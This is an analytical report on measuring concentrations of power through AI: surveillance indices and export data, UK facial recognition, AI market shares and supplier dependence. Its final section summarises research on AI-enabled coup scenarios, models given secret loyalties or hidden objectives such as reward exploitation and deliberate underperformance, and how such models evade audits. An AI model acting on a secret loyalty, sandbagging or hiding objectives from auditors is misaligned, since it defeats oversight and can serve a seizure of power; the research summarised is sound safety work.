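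Evaluators also know how to use language models to read large numbers of documents. An outside project already does this in Australia, where agencies publish statements about their use of AI. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* shows how Claude Opus 5.5 compares successive versions of one agency's statement. It found one substantive change in eleven months, the appointment of a chief AI officer. The statement contains all eight elements that the Australian standard requires, but it describes most uses in categories as broad as "compliance and fraud detection", so better reading can't recover the missing details.

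The British institute is better placed than the American one to get those details, because it belongs to the department that runs the transparency records. But that department has no complete list either, and neither institute has shown that it can make other parts of its government answer questions.

GAO has more experience than CAISSI with inventories of federal AI use. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reviewed 11 agencies' inventories and found that reported uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. An earlier GAO audit had found inventories incomplete or inaccurate. GAO also works for Congress, so it can report on the executive branch from outside it. CAISSI would probably achieve more by lending GAO people who can interpret a model's logs and test its human reviewers than by starting its own inventory.

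## The international spread of AI surveillance

Official inventories are little help in tracking surveillance around the world, because many governments deliberately hide their capabilities. Researchers instead piece together evidence from press reports, company advertising and contracts. These sources mostly show which governments have a surveillance system. Researchers need other evidence to find out whether governments use these systems, and whether using them makes those governments harder to oppose.

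### Counting countries

The AI Global Surveillance Index, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was one of the first attempts to count the countries using AI surveillance worldwide. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) counted a country if there was public evidence that its government had at least one of three technologies: facial recognition, "smart policing" software, or smart city platforms that serve public security, usually by connecting cameras and sensors to a command centre.

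One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources, in English and other languages. They trusted major international newspapers most and national outlets next, and used blogs and similar pages only when several sources agreed. Feldstein (2022) repeated the count in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, with sources up to March 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

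| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with documented AI surveillance | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
| Smart city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | Not a category | 38 |

Some of this increase may come from changes in the index. The later version covers "AI and big data", a broader category, and adds social media monitoring. Its sources also go back to 2012, so it may still include systems that governments have since abandoned.

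The 2019 paper's comparison with an earlier report is more doubtful. That report, by another organisation, found Chinese surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries. A year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65 and described this as a rise. But two teams using different methods could easily get different totals even if nothing had changed.

The index records only whether a system is present, so a country that watches its whole population counts the same as one with a few cameras. IPVM, which reports on the video surveillance industry, objects in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that this misrepresents the difference between China, where use is far heavier, and Western democracies. IPVM also found serious errors in the index's lists of key suppliers, and the index's author then corrected some of those errors. The Carnegie paper defends the yes-or-no measure on the grounds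 that too little was known about how governments used these systems to score them without a lot of guesswork.

Secrecy can make a country appear to use less AI surveillance than it does. In 2019 the AI Global Surveillance Index counted 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies as users of the technology. It left out Belarus and Turkmenistan, among others, because the evidence was only circumstantial. Democracies may have been quicker to buy the technology, but their journalists are also freer to report its use.

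Errors can also overstate surveillance. A Thai minister boasted of a smart city in Phuket that would track tourists with wristbands, but a Thai technology expert told Feldstein that the project turned out to be free Wi-Fi.

### Following the sales

Economists have tried to record who sells the technology to whom. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) started with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's index. Their software extracted the buyer's country, the seller and the year from each, and a research assistant checked the results. Only 313 described an actual international deal.

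They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies named in the index and other surveillance companies listed in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. China had 250 and the United States had 215.

The paper counts announced deals, not shipments, and only about 5% of the announcements give a price. Although its subject is facial recognition, the category is broad, and the examples include a German company's security equipment for a bridge and an Israeli company's help with Brazilian drug investigations. The paper also counts sales to private companies, on the grounds that many of them are government subcontractors.

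To test whether the pattern was specific to surveillance, the researchers compared these deals with trade in other "frontier technologies", using customs categories associated with robotics, genomics and similar fields. They looked only at whether one country sold anything in a category to another, and adjusted for the size of both economies and the distance between them.

Relative to its exports of other frontier technologies, China had a 47-percentage-point advantage over the average country in exporting surveillance AI. But the average country exports hardly any surveillance AI, so the United States is a more useful comparison. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

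Beraja and colleagues report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but only relative to their other imports. These countries were 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to buy a typical frontier technology from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, at half a point. So they bought surveillance AI about as readily as mature democracies did, while buying less of other frontier technologies. Mature democracies still made more than twice as many deals each, 18.2 against 8.5. This makes the results easier to reconcile with the high figure for democracies in Feldstein's index.

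Chinese sales lean towards less democratic buyers. The estimated difference is 22 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42. The American difference is indistinguishable from zero.

Most worryingly, when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers found no such increase in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in purchases of other frontier technologies. They also found none in the years before the unrest, which they take as a sign that the unrest caused the purchases.

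That is plausible, but yearly data can't show whether a deal came before or after that year's riots. The measure of unrest is also very broad, counting news reports of "demands", "disapproval" and "investigations" as well as protests and violence. The smallest estimate, 7 points, is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The paper tests several other explanations for China's sales:

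- Chinese aid might come with Chinese technology. Countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy. Feldstein gives examples of Chinese loans supporting such purchases, as in Mauritius, so finance may matter in particular cases without explaining the overall pattern.
- American companies might be refusing to sell. Three of the 23 in the data had announced restrictions, the first in 2018. Chinese sales already leaned towards autocracies before then, though less strongly.
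- American companies might be hiding embarrassing sales. Leaving the United States out of the comparison hardly changed the results, and companies of both countries had publicly announced deals with Gulf monarchies.
- Unrest might simply coincide with more Chinese investment. Investment in infrastructure and construction did not rise with unrest, but imports of Chinese weapons did.

The researchers could not test whether the Chinese government subsidises these exports, or whether Chinese products are better suited to political control.

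### From possession to use in Britain

Britain is a good example of what a count of countries leaves out, because its police and courts have published a lot about live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, have used it since 2016. That would be enough for Britain to count as an adopter under the index's rule, and nothing since then would change its entry.

Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain how the facial recognition system works in their judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. A camera captures the faces of people walking past, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score is high enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the numbers for anyone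 who doesn't trigger an alert.

Many local councils have bought security cameras with built-in facial recognition. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that some had not used the function, while Preston and North Tyneside were each using it on more than 100 cameras. Purchase records might not show this difference.

Police use of facial recognition is better measured by how many faces they scan, for how long and against which list. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested facial recognition cameras on street furniture in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force's announcement, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*,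 implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in those six months. A monitor would want to know if they began running for 100 hours a week.

The same amount of face scanning can have very different results, which may depend on the places, the watchlists or the officers' responses. Police on London's railways scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

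The watchlists deserve as much attention as the cameras. At this year's Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders who were on a watchlist and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Many people would support such checks, but a government could use the same procedure to check on members of an opposition party.

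Police also have a lot of choice about where to put the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's policy allows them in a "crime hotspot", among other places. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across, and a hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Because either is enough, between a quarter and a half of all hexagons could qualify at any time. Even the command area with the least crime must have some hotspots, because each hexagon is compared only with others in the same area.

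### Whether surveillance changes politics

Arrests show an effect on policing, but not necessarily on political power. Crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but it might have fallen without the cameras. Comparing Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras would give better evidence of their effect on crime.

The more important question about power is whether people become less willing or less able to oppose the government. Silkie Carlo, who brought the London case with Shaun Thompson, often attends or organises protests and was worried about facial recognition at them. To find out whether such worries keep people away, researchers would need to know which protests police had scanned and to ask both people who attended and people who stayed at home.

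Whether a court can stop the police matters too. Facial recognition had wrongly matched Thompson with his brother. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. In April 2026 the High Court rejected the challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that there would be an appeal.

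The judges decided that the policy gave officers clear enough limits, which is narrower than deciding that facial recognition is lawful. The claimants did not argue that scanning so many people was disproportionate, and covert use was outside the case. The court also declined to consider permanent cameras or a connection to ordinary security cameras, calling this speculation. A monitor meant to give early warning would have to consider both developments.

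In November the British government promised a specific law and an independent watchdog, which could ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules. In the same announcement, it mentioned an £11 million programme to triple the number of facial recognition vans. Britain may therefore end up with both much more surveillance and stronger checks on it, and a count of cameras would miss the stronger checks.

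The international evidence on political effects is weaker. Beraja and colleagues found that elections deteriorated more in autocracies and weak democracies that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest. They do not claim that the technology caused this. A government that wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections.

They also found that one of 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter importers. If imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five.

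Reporting on individual cases can show more than a database of contracts, including direct evidence of political use. Feldstein describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters found that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by intercepting their messages and tracking their phones.

### What an accuracy test can and cannot find

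Testing a recognition system is close to what model evaluators already do. NIST, the American standards agency, has long tested face recognition algorithms. Evaluators can run a system on a set of faces, some on a watchlist and some not, and count how often it identifies people correctly and how often it flags the wrong ones. Lowering the score needed for an alert catches more people on the watchlist but produces more false alerts, so a result means little unless the evaluators state the score they used.

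Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* gives an example from a police force east of London. At one setting, Corsight's system correctly identified 94% of black men but only 86% of white men, so it was more than twice as likely to miss a white man on the watchlist as a black man.

Evaluators would also help readers interpret the figures police publish. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) describes two operations in Peterborough in which police scanned 56,534 faces and received ten alerts, nine of them confirmed. Assuming the tenth was false, the error rate was one in 56,534 faces, which is more relevant to a passer-by, or one in ten alerts, which is more relevant to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert.

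Eight of the ten people falsely flagged by the London system in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even if half the people scanned had been black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time. But the algorithm may not be the only reason, because if most of the faces on a watchlist are black, black passers-by have more chances of resembling one of them. Evaluators would need the watchlists as well as the software to separate the two effects.

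The results of good tests also have to reach the people who can act on them. Police forces across Britain use another algorithm to search photographs in a national database. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of bias in the algorithm only in late 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing.

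An accuracy test can't show where a system is installed, who is on the watchlist or whether a court can object. A perfectly accurate system might be more dangerous if a repressive government used it, because it would make fewer mistakes about who attended a protest. The experience of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more relevant to these questions than an evaluator's. The ICO has audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

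An institute would have no such right of inspection outside its own country. It could still improve the search for contracts, because Beraja and colleagues relied on machine translation for foreign-language sources. To estimate how many deals their software missed, they checked 206 sources it had rejected and found two deals, but all 206 sources concerned Google. Evaluators could have a current language model read the originals, then ask native speakers to check a random sample in each language.

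The rest requires people who know the country. A monitor would need Chinese to follow the largest exporter, and languages such as Serbian, Thai, Arabic or French to read tenders, court rulings and local news in the buying countries. It would need someone who knows which ministry controls the police, whether judges ever rule against that ministry, and which newspapers can report freely. Engineers and procurement officials could say whether a system works, while defence lawyers and protest organisers might know how police use it. Some of them would take a serious risk by talking to a foreign government's institute, so universities and human rights groups may be better placed to interview them.

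Researchers may also miss evidence if they start looking too late. Huawei's plan to install 1,000 cameras in Belgrade caused an outcry in Serbia. The company also published a case study about police in a Chinese city who used similar technology, and images sent by Serbian police, to catch a hit-and-run suspect who had fled there from Serbia. This account of cooperation between the two countries' police is no longer online.

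## Market shares and adoption of AI models

A supplier whose AI everybody depended on could raise its prices, dictate conditions or threaten to leave a country that regulated it. Market shares could help identify such a supplier, but the leading company can differ depending on whether share is measured by revenue, users, tokens, downloads or business customers.

### Five ways to count

Revenue measures what customers pay. A count of users gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe a month and a programmer who uses a model all day. Counting tokens corrects this but favours cheap models and automated jobs. Suppose company A processes 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and company B processes 900 million at $1 per million. A has 10% of the tokens and 53% of the revenue. Download counts cover only open-weight models, so they omit a company's best model if the company keeps it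 private. A count of business customers gives a corner shop and a bank equal weight, and it misses customers who buy through another company. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reports that IBM builds OpenAI's models into the platform it uses to serve consulting clients. Those clients may never appear on OpenAI's customer list.

The best public adoption figures are for open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models 476 million. Qwen was also the basis for 69% of new derivatives (adapted versions that other developers publish), compared with 11% for Llama.

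The order is very different on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens there and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Meta's share appears as zero because OpenRouter supplied data only for each month's ten most-used open models, and no Llama model made the top ten that month.

These differences partly reflect the size of the models. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as six rival organisations combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads.

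The choice of measure could decide whether the industry counts as highly concentrated, meaning an HHI above 1,800. Qwen's 46% share of tracked downloads alone would contribute more than 2,100 points, and its 69% share of new derivatives would contribute 4,761. On OpenRouter, the two leaders together would contribute about 1,700, so whether the total exceeded 1,800 would depend on the smaller companies' shares.

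Popularity doesn't necessarily bring in money either. Z.ai's GLM-5 had 4.4 million downloads in its first 30 days, compared with 2.7 million for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which would cover less than three days of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power. Cloud companies can host open models and charge for them, so a developer may earn nothing from tokens that count towards its share.

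### CAISI's measurements of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek that covered adoption as well as performance, cost and security. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, states that DeepSeek lagged behind the American models in all four areas. It also reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

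CAISI also measured requests on OpenRouter and counted derivative models, among possible other measures. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million OpenRouter requests in its first four weeks. This was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That model was presumably gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a CAISI chart showing that from February 2025 developers were uploading more models derived from Chinese models than from American ones.

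These results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that DeepSeek lagged in adoption. It may have been far behind ChatGPT but ahead of an American open-weight model on OpenRouter. The growth figure doesn't show the level of adoption, because a rise from 1,000 downloads to 11,000 is the same percentage as a rise from one million to 11 million. Commerce Secretary Lutnick nevertheless presented the evaluation as clear evidence that "American AI dominates".

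CAISI made a more careful comparison when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. It compared downloads at the same model age, since older models have had longer to accumulate them. One month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at that age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. In the results, published in December, CAISI concluded that other open models had been more widely adopted.

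However, Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware, while small models can run almost anywhere. Lambert and Brand designed their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to allow for this:

RAM = the model's downloads ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

A score above 1 means that the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked one. After 30 days Kimi K2 Thinking had 385,000 downloads and the threshold was about 217,000, so its score was 1.77. Lambert and Brand give these figures for five large models:

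| Model | Downloads after 30 days | RAM | Downloads after 90 days | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 385,000 | 1.77 | 1.1 million | 1.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4 million | 6.43 | 10.4 million | 9.55 |
| GLM-5 | 4.4 million | 20.21 | 8.1 million | 7.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.7 million | 13.09 | 10.3 million | 21.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 114,000 | 0.52 | 648,000 | 0.59 |

Kimi K2 Thinking therefore did respectably for such a large model. Its downloads were 14% of gpt-oss-120b's after a month, so CAISI's "less than 5%" presumably also counts gpt-oss-20b, which is much smaller and easier to run. But the audience for open models was growing quickly. Total tracked downloads rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, so Kimi K2 Thinking had more potential users than R1 did ten months earlier, and still did much worse. RAM has a similar weakness, because some of the models that set its thresholds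 came out when the audience was smaller.

A single early measurement can also miss later changes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had over nine times as many downloads after 90 days as its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking. DeepSeek V3.2 looked like a failure after 90 days but had reached 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026. The total doesn't show whether people had started using it heavily or automated systems had started downloading it repeatedly.

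CAISI did not continue its adoption measurements in its main assessments of 2026. Its May assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capabilities and cost. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capabilities, security and safeguards, and gave Z.ai's revenue and market value as background but no adoption figures. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also published in July, was about hacking skills. CAISI may still be measuring foreign adoption without publishing the results, since assessing it remains one of its tasks.

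The published adoption figures stopped at a time when they could have helped show whether lower costs were winning customers for DeepSeek. In 2025, CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### What download counts leave out

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Developers often set up automatic tests that fetch a small model repeatedly, which inflates its total. A company that fetches a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees may add only one download. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so the public figures include the download but none of the thousands of answers the model then generated.

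Meinhardt and colleagues warn that no central source has complete data on adoption, because people can run open models on any suitable hardware. Some people also download models from platforms other than Hugging Face, such as ModelScope. Even the Hugging Face figures depend on which models the analyst includes. Meinhardt and colleagues put Chinese developers' share at 17.1% of all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025. Lambert and Brand put it at 56% of total downloads up to March 2026, but they cover a different period and exclude from the total the many models that don't generate text.

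Popularity on a public platform is also easy to fake. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024. A developer that wanted to look popular, or an opponent who wanted to discredit a monitor, could presumably distort such figures on purpose.

Lambert and Brand reply that the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This is convincing for countries, since Chinese models had 56% of downloads, 70% of new derivatives and over 70% of OpenRouter tokens by early 2026. The correlation is much less useful for individual companies. Xiaomi rose from nothing to 27.2% of OpenRouter tokens within about a month without many downloads, while Meta kept the second-highest download total after dropping out of OpenRouter's top ten.

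Even an accurate count of downloads would be a poor measure of power. Alibaba can't take back a Qwen model that somebody has already copied, whereas a company that runs a closed model can cut off a customer. Developers of open models may gain influence more slowly. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives. If Luong is right, Alibaba has some influence over what other developers build next, but it would lose that influence if they moved to a better open model.

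### Counting ties between companies

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* records business ties between organisations. The researchers started with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for news of their deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract each tie, such as an investment, a partnership or a supply agreement, from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning the data, they had a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

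The researchers checked 50 random entries by hand. They confirmed 45, found one mistake, and could not check the other four for reasons such as the source having disappeared. This suggests that the recorded ties are mostly real, but it doesn't show how many ties are missing. The searches were in English, many deals are secret, and coverage is best near the original 36 companies.

The study's HHI for companies that deal in chips and computing power is 0.054, or 540 points, far below the 1,800 threshold. This does not show that the market for AI chips is competitive, because Nvidia's chips alone provide most of the world's AI compute, and a share above 50% adds more than 2,500 points to an HHI.

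The two figures differ because the study counts ties instead of sales. A contract for a million chips has the same weight as one for a hundred. A tie that the press reports in six different months counts six times as much as an equally important one reported once.

The index also includes buyers, which lowers it further. If one company sold chips to 739 customers who had no other ties, a competition authority would count only the seller, which has 100% of sales, and get an HHI of 10,000. If each tie counts once for each of its two companies, as the study's definition seems to imply, the seller has 50% of the total and the customers share the rest. The HHI is then about 2,500, even though the customers have no other supplier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cautions that weighting companies by revenue would probably show higher concentration.

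The study's conclusion that concentration is rising is also doubtful. The Gini coefficient and the share of ties held by the top 10% of companies both rose. But 1/HHI also rose, so concentration as measured by the HHI fell. Many new companies with one or two ties each could produce both results by making the network more unequal while reducing the biggest companies' share of it.

The map is more useful for finding dependencies. Google has the most ties, but Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps, counting its customers and their customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, is not among the 15 companies with the most ties, but it comes first in a ranking that places suppliers above their customers. The map can also reveal indirect links. For example, one entry records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from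 Microsoft. An investigator could start from such an entry and ask for the contract.

### How competition economists judge market power

Competition economists define a market before they calculate shares of it. They ask whether a company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise its prices slightly, usually by 5%. If the profit on each sale is 60% of the price, a 5% increase is profitable as long as the company loses less than 5 ÷ (5 + 60), or 7.7%, of its sales. If it would lose more than that to open-weight models, the market has to include those models too, which changes every company's share.

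Some AI products may belong to an older market, such as search. In October 2025, Britain's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the authority to consider stricter rules for the company. The decision covered Google's AI-generated answers. Counting chatbot users would miss people who read those answers in search results.

Economists also consider how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers. A business that changes its AI supplier may have to rewrite its software, retrain staff, move its data and pay to end a contract. A company with 30% of the market could have a lot of power over its existing customers if these switching costs are high, while one with 70% might still lose its share if they are low.

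Internal documents help because they show what managers believed before an investigator asked. They can provide evidence of competition and switching costs, which model testing can't reveal. An email in which managers decide to cut prices after a rival's launch is good evidence that the two companies compete. A plan to raise prices once customers have moved their data is evidence of switching costs.

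In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies, including Alphabet and Amazon, and AI developers. These partnerships matter because market shares are calculated as if the partners were separate competitors, although their contracts may connect them closely. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and reportedly keeps access to its technology until 2032. If an investment required the developer to spend the money on the investor's cloud, or gave the investor a right to see the developer's plans, the developer might struggle to leave or to compete. Economists have to read the agreements, including any terms on exclusivity and access to information, to find out whether they contain such conditions.

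### Tracking dependence on suppliers

Financial regulators similarly need to know whether one AI supplier's failure would put many banks in trouble at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposes indicators for this in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). These indicators would also help anyone monitoring the concentration of AI power, because a supplier whose failure would be disastrous can also credibly threaten to withdraw its services.

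The proposal separates several things that a market share runs together:

- Criticality, or whether a bank could keep working without the service. Regulators could keep registers of critical AI services.
- Concentration, including how many critical services depend on one supplier or on several closely connected ones.
- Substitutability, which covers the price and performance of the alternatives, the number of competing suppliers, and the cost and time needed to switch.
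- Systemic importance, such as the share of the financial sector's assets held by institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI.

British survey results show why a monitor needs more than one of these measures. In 2024 the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the suppliers that financial firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. These shares count mentions, not spending. But the firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that outside companies had implemented as highly important to their business.

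Regulators mostly rely on the firms' judgement, which may be wrong. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

Inconsistent definitions are also a problem. Some banks that buy and modify a model report it as an outside product, while others report it as their own. Many banks also depend on suppliers they never deal with, such as the company that makes the chips in their cloud provider's data centres.

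Service outages test dependence more directly. The board cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage is close to an experiment because it removes one supplier for a few hours while most other things stay the same. But it shows only short-term dependence, because customers who struggle during an outage may be able to switch suppliers within a month.

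### Testing whether customers could switch

Model evaluators could contribute most by measuring substitutability. The board found little evidence that financial authorities examine it in depth, and it suggests public leaderboards as a source on price and performance. Evaluators can provide better evidence than leaderboards do. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI used tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private, and found V4 Pro closer to a model eight months old. A regulator who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated how easily customers could replace a leading American model.

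Evaluators could also run a switching test with a willing bank or ministry. They would take a sample of its real work, replace the current model with a rival's, and measure how much the results worsened. Engineers would then adapt the prompts and software until the results recovered, and record the time and cost. The test uses the same skills as elicitation and would produce an estimate of switching costs, which economists usually have to infer from surveys or past behaviour.

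The test would still leave out contracts, staff habits and legal restrictions. A bank might reject a Chinese model that passed every test because the bank's regulator would object. CAISI's security results could help explain such decisions. In its 2025 evaluation, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models.

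An institute that needs to examine sales, contracts and internal documents would do better to work with a competition authority than to train its own staff. It could offer the authority test results in return. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggests that financial regulators could ask competition authorities about conditions in suppliers' markets. An institute could also resume CAISI's adoption figures at little cost, provided that it published downloads, tokens and derivatives separately, compared models of similar size and age, and kept measuring them after the first month.

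## Questions about power that model testing can answer

A switching test would show how strong a hold one supplier has over one customer. Other facts about power are even closer to the institutes' usual work because they are facts about the models themselves: whether a model secretly favours somebody, whether its developer has a much stronger model that nobody outside the company can use, and whether a model that does a ministry's work would refuse an order to break the law. Ownership records and contracts reveal very little about these things, but an evaluator with enough access can test for them.

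### How a secret loyalty could lead to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how a handful of people might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. In one scenario, an AI company's chief executive replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only the executive. These systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation does the same to its successor. The armed forces eventually buy equipment that runs on these models, test it and find nothing wrong. The executive can then order the equipment to carry out a coup. It need not make up all of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out of the way.

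The scenario, which Forethought published in April 2025, requires AI far more capable than the models of that time. It could also fail for practical reasons. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that an automated army would contain hundreds of different AI systems, and that controlling them all through one company's models might be too hard. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but calls the number "very made up".

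*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a model as secretly loyal only if somebody deliberately made it so and did not disclose this to users, operators or auditors. The beneficiary could be a government, a company or one person. The loyalty might affect the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances, or the model might look for chances to act on it in every conversation.

A test can't easily establish that somebody deliberately gave a model a secret loyalty. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but called it unintended, and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Evaluators could measure how often this happened, but to decide whether it was a secret loyalty, they would need evidence of what xAI's staff had intended,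 such as training records and internal messages.

### What audits for hidden objectives have found

In an audit for hidden objectives, auditors question the model and put it in many situations. They compare how it behaves when one person stands to gain with how it behaves when a similar person does. They may also read its internal activity and examine its training data. To test how well these methods work, researchers give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

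*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. In the other, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Many, such as flattering the user, have little to do with power, but one is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write a wide range of prompts, raised the success rate to 58%. On the models that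 were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the success rate by about seven percentage points on some models and lowered it on others, partly because the agent followed false leads. An institute that gained deeper access would therefore also need investigators who could use it. Real loyalties might be harder to find than the behaviours tested here, because the researchers added each behaviour with narrow extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces.

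Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something closer to the coup scenario. They made models that behaved normally except in narrow circumstances, when they encouraged users to do harmful things that would benefit a particular politician. The main models did this about 70% of the time in conversations designed to bring it out. But auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about never found the loyalty in 3,150 attempts across seven models, although in a third of those attempts they knew the circumstances in which it would appear. When they knew the politician, their best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most combinations of technique and model still failed every time.

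Leading questions also produced false alarms. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, a small model that had not been given a loyalty still gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations. Auditors therefore have to run the same questions on a comparable model they trust.

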